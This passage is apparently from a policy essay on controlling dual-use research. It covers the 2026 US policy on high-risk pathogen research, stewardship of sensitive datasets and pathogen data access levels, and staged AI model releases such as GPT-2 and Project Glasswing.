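3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in farming.

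The seven outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, they led to a review if the agent was one of 15. Now they apply to any agent and lead to a refusal. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on consequences. A list is easy to apply because a researcher only has to look up a name, but neither mousepox nor horsepox was on the 2012 list. A test based on consequences can cover both if someone can predict those consequences.

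Research that only might produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research and can still be funded after a review. The lead scientist must declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either class. If it might, the scientist and a university panel of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund it, the scientist and panel write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and a single independent board created by this policy has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

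After the grant begins, scientists must keep checking their work against the definitions. If it may have crossed into the prohibited class, they must stop and report that within 24 hours. This partly addresses the mousepox problem, because a surprising result leads to a second judgment while the samples are still in one laboratory, although the researchers already know the result by then.

The policy leaves nearly all decisions about publication to the journals. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information attached to their funding. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for this kind of research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. A plan for reducing risk may include warning a publisher before submission, and institutions are to avoid releasing information that compromises national security,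 but no official is responsible for approving manuscripts. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office, says there is no intention to impede publishing. The 1918 reconstruction could not get federal money today, so the question of whether to publish it would arise only if someone else paid for the work. The policy urges institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, but it leaves rules for private research to a working group and, if need be, to Congress, so it still largely doesn't cover a company like the one behind the horsepox project.

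Work done purely on a computer is also outside the prohibition, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. A team may use federal money to design new biological agents or to build software that designs them. The policy applies once someone proposes to make one. The White House science office is to gather an interagency group to monitor where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration chose monitoring over a funding ban even though its own AI plan had warned of AI helping people synthesise pathogens. Waiting until someone proposes to make an agent seems reasonable when the design stays with its makers, but less so when anyone can download the design or the software, because the person who makes the agent might not be a federal grantee.

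### Too lax, too strict, or just unclear

Scientists who agree on little else agree that the new policy's wording is vague. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade, said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall, who had high hopes for the 2024 rules, thought the new ones were meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

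The text supports Lipsitch. It prohibits a project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while a project with the potential for one may go to review. It defines "potential" as an outcome that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood" but does not define "substantial risk", even though the difference between the two terms determines whether a project is banned or may be reviewed. A potentially dangerous project must also have a plan for reducing risks to be approved, but the text defines this plan as not being a plan for carrying out potentially dangerous research. Read strictly, that definition would leave the board nothing to approve.

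Taken alone, several of the seven outcomes also describe ordinary laboratory work. Researchers routinely adapt human viruses to mice, which changes the range of hosts, and they study how bacteria become resistant to drugs. The second half of the test, about serious consequences, is supposed to let such projects through. How well it works will depend on the people applying it, and the paused tuberculosis projects are a bad sign because, as critics quoted by Huxiu point out, tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

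Earlier rules affected research well beyond their formal scope. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins told Undark that officials put all his laboratory's work on seasonal influenza on hold after the 2014 pause, though he was not proposing to create a new virus. Another scientist applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations already circulating in the Covid-19 virus, using a weakened strain. Expert reviewers thought the project worth funding, but it had to go through the 2017 review. The team spent hundreds of hours on paperwork with no template to follow and submitted it in January 2024. In July they learned that the committee had rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. These are scientists' accounts of their own projects, so they don't establish how common such delays are. But they suggest that the three lines of research formally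 flagged by 2023 are a poor measure of how much the system hindered research.

NIH's director defends the explicit prohibition in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) by arguing that this research can endanger American lives. The American Society for Microbiology answers that ending broadly defined categories of research will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the money should go into safer facilities and training. That would reduce accidents, but not the risk from results that are dangerous to know. From my reading of both sides, the stronger objection is about clarity.

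A scientist who cannot tell whether an experiment is allowed, and who could lose funding for five years by guessing wrong, will probably choose a different experiment.

Guidance from the agencies could settle much of this. The policy gives them 120 days to issue it in one place (until 17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (until mid-January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps the flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review board exist. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. An agency may have published guidance since, but there was no sign of any by then, and some of the paused projects had been waiting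 for more than a year.

### Papers and models

Pathogen papers, like open model weights, are easy to copy and impossible to recall. Proposals to give a model's weights only to vetted researchers also closely parallel the H5N1 dispute, because each researcher would hold a full copy, as the vetted readers of the two papers would have.

Someone who wants to misuse a dangerous paper still needs the pathogen or the means to make it, a suitable laboratory, and practical skills that a methods section does not convey. Each of these gives somebody else a chance to notice or refuse. American laboratories must run background checks on staff before they handle certain pathogens, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. NIH rules issued on 13 November 2026, and listed by Harvard Medical School, set deadlines for federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that follow the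 national screening policy. The deadline is 13 July 2027 for synthetic DNA and RNA, and 11 October 2027 for the machines that make them. A misuser is unlikely to be a federal grantee, but a supplier that wants to keep its university customers will have to screen, and may well screen everybody. Screening applies late binding to materials, because the supplier judges each order even if the sequence is already public.

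Someone who downloads a model has a working tool and needs only a computer that can run it. For a cyberattack or a deepfake, they may not need anything more from a supplier who could refuse. If the danger is biological, they must still pass the same laboratory checkpoints as someone working from a paper, and the 2026 policy relies on those checkpoints when it lets computational work proceed. The checkpoints offer less protection if a novice can learn the practical skills from a model, and safety then depends more on controlling materials.

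Models also differ from papers in what can be held back. An editor can cut a methods section because a specialist can see which passages matter. Dangerous knowledge can't be located and deleted from a model's weights in the same way, and the nearest equivalent, leaving biological data out of training, has to happen before the model exists. However, a developer can keep the weights and let people use the model through a hosted service. The 2012 board had no such option, because scientists who have read a method retain the knowledge.

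Control through funding is harder to apply to AI. NIH could stop most American experiments like the H5N1 ones by refusing to pay for them, because few laboratories did them and those laboratories depended on its grants. Private investors and company revenue pay for the largest AI models, so a government that wanted to judge those models before training would need a law rather than a grant condition.

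## Sensitive datasets: approving each use

The makers of a sensitive dataset can put it online for anyone to copy, or leave it with a custodian who considers each request. Computer-vision researchers put several large collections of faces online. NIH has considered each request for human genetic data since 2007, and in 2026 a group of scientists proposed something similar for data on dangerous viruses.

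### Face datasets after withdrawal

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced what became of three open datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, consisted of news photographs. Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC, from the same year, came from video of people on Duke University's campus, and researchers used it to test software that follows a person from one camera to the next. The people in MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had not consented, and companies tied to mass surveillance were among the users. The makers took both datasets down in April 2019, as critics drew attention to these problems.

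Peng and colleagues listed the derivatives of each dataset, including relabelled copies, cleaned versions and models trained on the images. They then collected papers that cited an original or a derivative and checked a sample of 946 to see which had used the data. For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample covered about a fifth of the papers they found.

| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
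|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Since this is a sample, the real total for 2020 must be in the hundreds. Only 12 of the 127 uses involved an original dataset, so most of this research could have gone ahead even if the originals had been completely withdrawn. One derivative, a set of cropped images called DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the Duke uses and was still available. Copies of the original MS-Celeb-1M were also still on file-sharing sites.

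A paper published in 2020 may report work that began before April 2019, so these counts don't show how many researchers knowingly ignored the withdrawal. Many may not have understood the withdrawal. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of the Duke researchers apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. Neither team asked people to stop using the data. The MS-Celeb-1M licence, which forbade redistribution, disappeared with the dataset's website.

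Derivatives also changed what people could do with the images. Of the 41 that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 made a new and ethically questionable application possible. One added masks to the faces in LFW, to help software recognise people who cover their faces. Seven added labels, such as race, gender or "attractiveness". The uses of LFW itself also changed over time. When it appeared in 2007, face recognition performed too poorly on it to be worth selling, so a reviewer would have had little reason to ask for a warning about commercial use. Companies later began to advertise their scores on it, and in 2019 its makers added a warning that nobody should use it to judge whether an algorithm was fit for commercial use.

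### Stewardship and its limits

Peng and colleagues want dataset makers to remain responsible after release, which they call stewardship. A steward would watch how people use the dataset and revise its terms when new problems appear. For riskier data, the steward would decide on each request. Anyone who wanted to make a derivative would need permission, unless the derivative was of a type approved in advance. Conferences would require authors to name the exact dataset they used and to check whether its makers had withdrawn it.

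Even a diligent steward would currently struggle to find a dataset's users. None of the 38 datasets and derivatives that Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which version a paper had used, or whether it had used one.

Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that their work already earns little recognition and that further duties would put people off. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, heard similar complaints from 18 makers of prominent datasets. Many of them had little money and had seen their data used in ways they did not expect. Peng and colleagues reply that conferences should reward the work better, but they accept that responsibility will always be some burden. They also set aside malicious users, whom most of these measures would not stop. A steward can refuse such users only by requiring people to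 apply for the data.

### How a genomic access committee works

NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds studies that link people's genes to their health and other traits. Part of the judgment happens before anyone asks for the data. The institution that submits a study certifies what the participants' consent allows, and NIH records any limits, such as a rule that researchers may use the data only to study one disease.

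NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* describes the application process. The applicant must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers may work on an approved project but cannot apply themselves. The applicant describes the proposed research, and an official with legal authority to bind the institution co-signs the request. By signing, both agree not to sell the data, pass it on or try to identify the participants. A committee of federal employees then compares the stated purpose with the recorded limits on the data's use, and may ask for more information if the research could stigmatise a group.

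Approval lasts a year. The researcher must then apply to renew it or file a closing report, disclosing publications and any security problems in either case. NIH (2026) warns that without these yearly reports it would know less about how people use the data and might see more incidents. NIH also publishes the names of approved users, so that participants can find out who has their data and why.

The committee mostly judges whether a use is legitimate and does not assess whether it is safe. Approved users can download the data, so ending their access does not by itself retrieve it. NIH has to rely on the user's institution, which has a strong reason to cooperate if its other scientists want data or grants.

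### Consent codes and dynamic consent

Some of the committee's work is simply checking that a request matches the donors' consent, which software can do if everyone describes consent in the same way. The Data Use Ontology, a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, provides codes for this. One code allows general research, another allows only health and biomedical research, and a third allows only research on a named disease. A program can compare a dataset's codes with those of a request. If donors agreed only to diabetes research, a diabetes study would match, but a study of schizophrenia or ancestry would not.

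*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 members of access committees around the world. Only 29% were interested in letting software approve or reject requests without human review for data open to general research, and only 14% for data limited to research on a particular disease. Their caution seems reasonable, because somebody has to translate old consent forms into codes, and 63% of the members said their committees often or always went back to the original form. A code also cannot show whether an applicant has stated the purpose truthfully.

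Consent codes preserve what donors agreed to when they signed, while dynamic consent lets donors change their minds, usually through a website or app where they can see proposed studies and accept or refuse each one. The donor then makes part of the decision about each use that the committee would otherwise make. This follows donors' wishes more closely but takes more effort from them, and if many stop answering, the remaining participants may no longer represent the population. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, describes signing a pile of forms to share his son's medical data and then receiving letters asking him to agree to particular studies. Donors who withdraw can keep their data out of future studies but cannot remove it from published results.

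### Delays, refusals and breaches

In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 36% of members said their committee took less than a week to decide and 58% said it took at least two weeks, including 27% who said it took about a month or more. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application. For 71% of the members, committee work was not a formal part of their job.

Applicants wait much longer than committees take to decide. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, 80 researchers recalled how long their first dbGaP request took, including the time to complete the application. Thirty got the data in under three months, and another 30 in three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned et al., 2019) estimates two to three months for a straightforward request and up to six for a complicated one. Lawyers at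 the researchers' own university had to review agreements, and one request to a Canadian partner needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. These surveys cover different years and databases, so the gap between committee time and total time is only approximate. Still, software that made every committee decision instant would probably remove less than half of the wait.

NIH usually refuses a request because of an inadequate letter from an ethics board, a purpose that conflicts with participants' consent, or a personnel error, such as applicants naming themselves as their institution's signing official. Applicants can correct the problem and try again, so many refusals are closer to requests for revision. NIH's guide gives no refusal rate.

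Known breaches are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations against 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. The total includes some that were not the users' fault, such as software errors and mistakes by the scientists who submitted data. But it probably misses users who misused the data and kept quiet. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2025 that NIH had found violations through progress reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers, and had no procedures for monitoring compliance comprehensively.

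The clearest advantage of controlled access is that the custodian knows who has the data. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes a dataset that included a participant who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked the 49 approved users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies and all the resulting analyses, and confirmed that they had. The makers of DukeMTMC could not have done this, because they had no list of who had downloaded their dataset.

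A custodian that wants more than the user's promise can keep the data on its own machines. In a trusted research environment, researchers submit code to run on the data and take away only results that the custodian has checked. England's OpenSAFELY platform works this way with patients' health records. The researchers never hold the records, so they cannot leak them or quietly reuse them for another purpose.

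### Biosecurity Data Levels

Genomic access rules protect the people whose data is shared, but misuse of pathogen data mainly endangers everyone else, and research policy has paid less attention to that danger. Bezuidenhout and Morrison, in *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (2016), observed that dual-use policy concentrated on journal articles and neglected raw data and databases. Scientists also received conflicting instructions. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, asked applicants to confirm that they had considered harmful misuse, but also expected them to share data with as few restrictions as possible. NIH's recent plans would not close the gap in policy on pathogen data. Its draft revision of the genomic rules, open for comment until March 2026, would limit them to human data, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance.

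In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a proposal to sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it. The levels do not correspond to the safety levels of biological laboratories, despite the similar name. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the proposal, describes the BDLs in more detail.

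| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on download volume |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
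| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

At BDL-1 and BDL-2 the custodian mainly wants to know who the user is. Full late binding begins at BDL-3, where the custodian also judges the purpose.

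Bloomfield and colleagues want to prevent what they call capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to design more transmissible versions of a pandemic virus. They chose to control data partly because other controls are hard to apply in academic biology. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author, told The Cognitive Revolution that biologists routinely publish their models for others to modify, and that restricting the models looked intractable. Fewer people can produce data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, because doing so takes laboratories, money and expertise. Some developers have left virus data out of training, which weakened their models on virus-related tasks. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that other people can fine-tune those models on whatever data is still online. If the most dangerous data were unavailable, developers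 could worry less about publishing their models.

The proposal covers only new data, because nobody can take back what is already on the web. The history of MS-Celeb-1M supports that choice, which also keeps the restrictions narrow. Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay open and that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most, though she says nobody has the figures to check this.

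Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. These provisions respond to complaints about NIH's genomic committees, which can take months, sometimes appear arbitrary and offer little or no appeal. The rules would also apply to private companies, which US pathogen policy still largely leaves out.

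Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They present the levels as a first draft and expect the board to replace such wording with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

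### One dataset at five levels

Suppose a university group studies viruses in wild animals, and the viruses belong to a family that also infects people and could cause a pandemic. The group's records of where it caught each animal, and the animals' DNA, would be BDL-0, so the group could publish them at once. The virus genomes would be BDL-1, so anyone with a legitimate reason could open an account and download them, while the custodian kept a log.

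If the group measured which species each virus could infect, those results would be BDL-2, and users would have to prove who they were. Measurements of how well natural variants escape human antibodies would be BDL-3, so a vaccine researcher would have to explain the project and analyze the data on the custodian's machines. If the group found that an altered variant escaped immunity better than any known natural one, that result would be BDL-4. In the United States, a federally funded group might also have to stop the experiment and report it under the July 2026 policy.

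A derivative could belong to a different level from its source data. Someone who joined the open records to the antibody results would have a BDL-3 dataset, whereas an average across all the variants might be safe to publish. A model trained on the antibody results is harder to classify, because a custodian can check a table of averages before releasing it but cannot read a model's weights to see what it has learned. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar users from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

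### Costs, careers and unequal access

A trusted research environment with enough computing power to train AI models is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that small laboratories could not afford one, and want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees to support its running costs. Pannu would rather have universities and large collaborations build the platforms to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones. Under either plan, a laboratory that now posts its data for free would probably face fees or extra work.

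A group that restricts its dataset might also get little credit for the effort. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, raises this objection to a similar plan for controlling biological AI tools. Committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and most would not give a restricted release the same recognition. The objection applies equally to data and is close to what dataset makers told Peng and colleagues. Pannu argues that researchers would benefit from having scattered data in one place, ready for AI work. That would also partly answer a complaint by Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, that policy in this field concentrates on preventing misuse and does too little to promote the benefits.

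Access rules can also exclude people. If custodians of virus data copied dbGaP's eligibility rule, independent researchers could not apply, however good their projects. Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines, appeals and the shared platform, but these would help a scientist whom a committee treated unfairly more than one who was never eligible.

Controls on new data also don't restrict data already online. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way. Pannu responds that anyone can now download such data anonymously, so even minor barriers would make a difference.

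An outbreak would be the hardest test of the system. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, suggests that early laboratory results on the Covid-19 virus's spike protein might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Companies were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. The proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to lift these before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

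## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer plans in advance how to widen access, whereas an expert panel that lifted data restrictions during an outbreak would be doing so under pressure. The developer first offers the model to a few people, or publishes a weaker version, and looks at what happens before deciding whether to go further. Each decision covers everyone admitted at that stage, so the developer is still judging at release rather than at each use, but can do so several times.

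### Choosing the steps

A developer can publish small versions of a model before large ones, give more people access to the same model, or let existing users do more with it, such as fine-tune it as well as query it. The choice affects what the developer learns. A small public model attracts both good and bad users, but it may lack the abilities that cause concern. Selected partners use the real model, but the developer chose them because they seemed unlikely to misuse it, so their good conduct is poor evidence of how the public will behave.

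Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, complained that companies often made access decisions ad hoc. Meta's chief executive, for example, had said the company would not publish a model if doing so felt irresponsible, but Meta had not explained how it would decide. Kembery and Reed proposed that a company test its model separately under each kind of access, because a safeguard that works in a chat window may fail after fine-tuning. The company would also estimate what each group of users could do with the model, given their skill, time and money. If the evidence was unclear, it could run a long trial on a closely monitored service.

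They also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing access. A company might promise to stop if testers who can fine-tune the model get it to complete a cyberattack that no public model can complete. Without such a promise, somebody has to argue for stopping when the next launch is already planned and customers are waiting.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions. The forum post *Staged release* quotes OpenAI's account of what followed, which gives model sizes in parameters, another word for weights.

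| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Between stages, four outside research groups studied the model with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 wrote. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so the last increase in size made little difference to credibility. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could then produce propaganda for several ideologies. Researchers at the University of Texas studied whether software could detect text from fine-tuned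 versions, and a team at the University of Oregon looked for bias. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it had seen people discuss misuse. This was weak evidence about the largest version, which OpenAI had not previously released to the public. OpenAI could also have missed misuse by careful propagandists, who would have had no reason to reveal it.

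By then other people had copied the work. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in the summer that he had built his own version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size model trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint made no difference once somebody else published a model. OpenAI published its largest version about ten weeks later.

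Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping academics from checking its results. Defenders replied that the field needed to practise on a fairly harmless model before it built a dangerous one. The uneventful outcome may mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, or that the delay helped people prepare. It is hard to tell without a comparison case, but the first explanation seems more likely, because the Brown model was available for those ten weeks without any known disaster.

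OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, as a hosted service. *Staged release* says that the term then became vaguer and now covers almost any release that starts narrowly. Its author doubts that staging adds much when a model is only slightly better than its predecessors and the developer tests and monitors it well. But the post says that no laboratory seemed to be doing all of that very well, which makes a cautious start more useful.

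### Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged a release by user group in 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners used the model as a hosted service and never held its weights.

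Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. A week later it released a public version, Fable 5. According to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, this was the same underlying model with safeguards around its riskiest functions, including cybersecurity. The launch partners therefore had access for two months after the announcement, and for up to about three months in all, before the public got any version. They kept their advantage in security work after the public release, because the public version restricted that work. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

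The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the help of an older Claude model.

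### The model for the model: disclosing software flaws

Glasswing adapts a long-established practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits, commonly for 90 days, before publishing the details, so that the maker has time to write a patch. The deadline puts pressure on slow makers, and the secrecy keeps attackers from learning of the flaw from the researcher.

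In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and attackers must need time to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs. AI weakens all three, because attackers can search for flaws easily too and can compare the patched and unpatched programs within hours. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the head start now has to come from the laboratory, which can give defenders the better model first.

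Landolt and colleagues treat this as a race. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. Only an early release to defenders changes the two sides' relative position. If both get the new model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, and if neither gets it, their positions stay the same. This result holds across the values the researchers tried, but they took the two sides' abilities from a panel of language models asked to act as expert forecasters. It is therefore better evidence that early release helps defenders than that early access should last any particular length of time.

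A model also differs from a software flaw in ways that make flaw disclosure an imperfect guide to releasing models. Usually one software maker can repair a flaw, and the danger ends once users install the patch. A model that finds flaws can be used against any program, including those whose makers never had early access, and patching those programs does not remove its ability to find more flaws.

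Fixing vulnerabilities has been slower than finding them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the dashboard's May figures for open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
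| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of these reports are recent, some may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. Still, several maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time. Anthropic also publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing useful beforehand but lets anyone check the full details against it later.

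### Did the head start help?

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared Glasswing's 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. From April to September, the Glasswing firms' published flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more per firm each month. Flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, so the model was not finding only minor ones.

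Chinese firms are smaller and work under different disclosure rules. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China instead, the increase was only about 40% and less statistically certain. That comparison had to stop in May, before the programme expanded, so it may miss later gains.

The companies repaired flaws reported through one outside scheme as quickly as before. This looks better than the record of open-source projects, probably because large companies pay people to repair their products. But this result covers only flaws that the companies have fixed and published, and most of the 10,000 serious flaws were still unpublished in May.

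The number of published flaws that attackers exploited did not measurably change after the launch. The share exploited fell because the firms published many more flaws that nobody had been using. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase or decrease. He also cannot observe whether users installed the patches. So far there is good evidence that early access helped companies find flaws, but little about whether it made their customers safer.

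### A bank, an attacker and a deadline

A head start is useful only if defenders work hard during it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can remove flaws before the attacker starts. How hard the bank works depends on its liability, the share of the harm from a breach that it must pay for.

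Partial liability for the bank may be better than full liability. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to hurry, and the bank's additional spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window strengthens the case for full liability, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is shut out.

A longer window also delays the benefits to other users. The following example uses invented figures and is much simpler than Gans's model. Suppose that immediate release would cause an expected $40 million in damage, and that each month of exclusive access lets the bank remove half of the remaining expected damage. Other users gain $6 million for every month they have the model, until a better one replaces it ten months from now. Releasing it after two months gives them $48 million in benefits and causes an expected $10 million in damage, for a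 net gain of $38 million.

| Net gain, in $ millions | Release now | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example values | 20 | 34 | 38 | 37 | 0 |
| Other users gain $25 million a month | 210 | 205 | 190 | 170 | 0 |
| Other users gain $3 million a month, and the bank removes only 10% of the damage each month | −10 | −9 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

Staging is best in the first row. In the second, immediate release is best because a month's delay does more harm to other users than the repairs prevent. In the third, the developer should withhold the model because the bank repairs so slowly that no length of window makes release worthwhile.

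Suppose stricter liability would make the bank spend another $5 million on repairs, which would prevent $8 million in damage if the attacker did not react. With immediate release, the attacker hurries and the repairs prevent only $3 million in damage. With the two-month window, the bank can finish the repairs before the attacker has the model and prevent the full $8 million. Stricter liability is therefore worth its cost only with the window.

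Gans also finds that if AI makes both sides better at searching, staging becomes the best choice in more circumstances, but the best window does not necessarily get longer. Gans's model fits a bank better than it fits much of the software a bank relies on. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were short of time, and making them liable would not have given them more.

### From hosted access to open weights

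Glasswing partners got a hosted model, and Anthropic did not promise to publish its weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, proposes stages that can end with publishing the weights. Vetted defenders first query the model on the company's machines to find and repair weaknesses. The company then opens monitored access to the public and looks for patterns of misuse. Hosted fine-tuning goes further by letting users train the model on their own data, while the company keeps the weights and can still cut users off. Vetted safety researchers may also study the model's internals.

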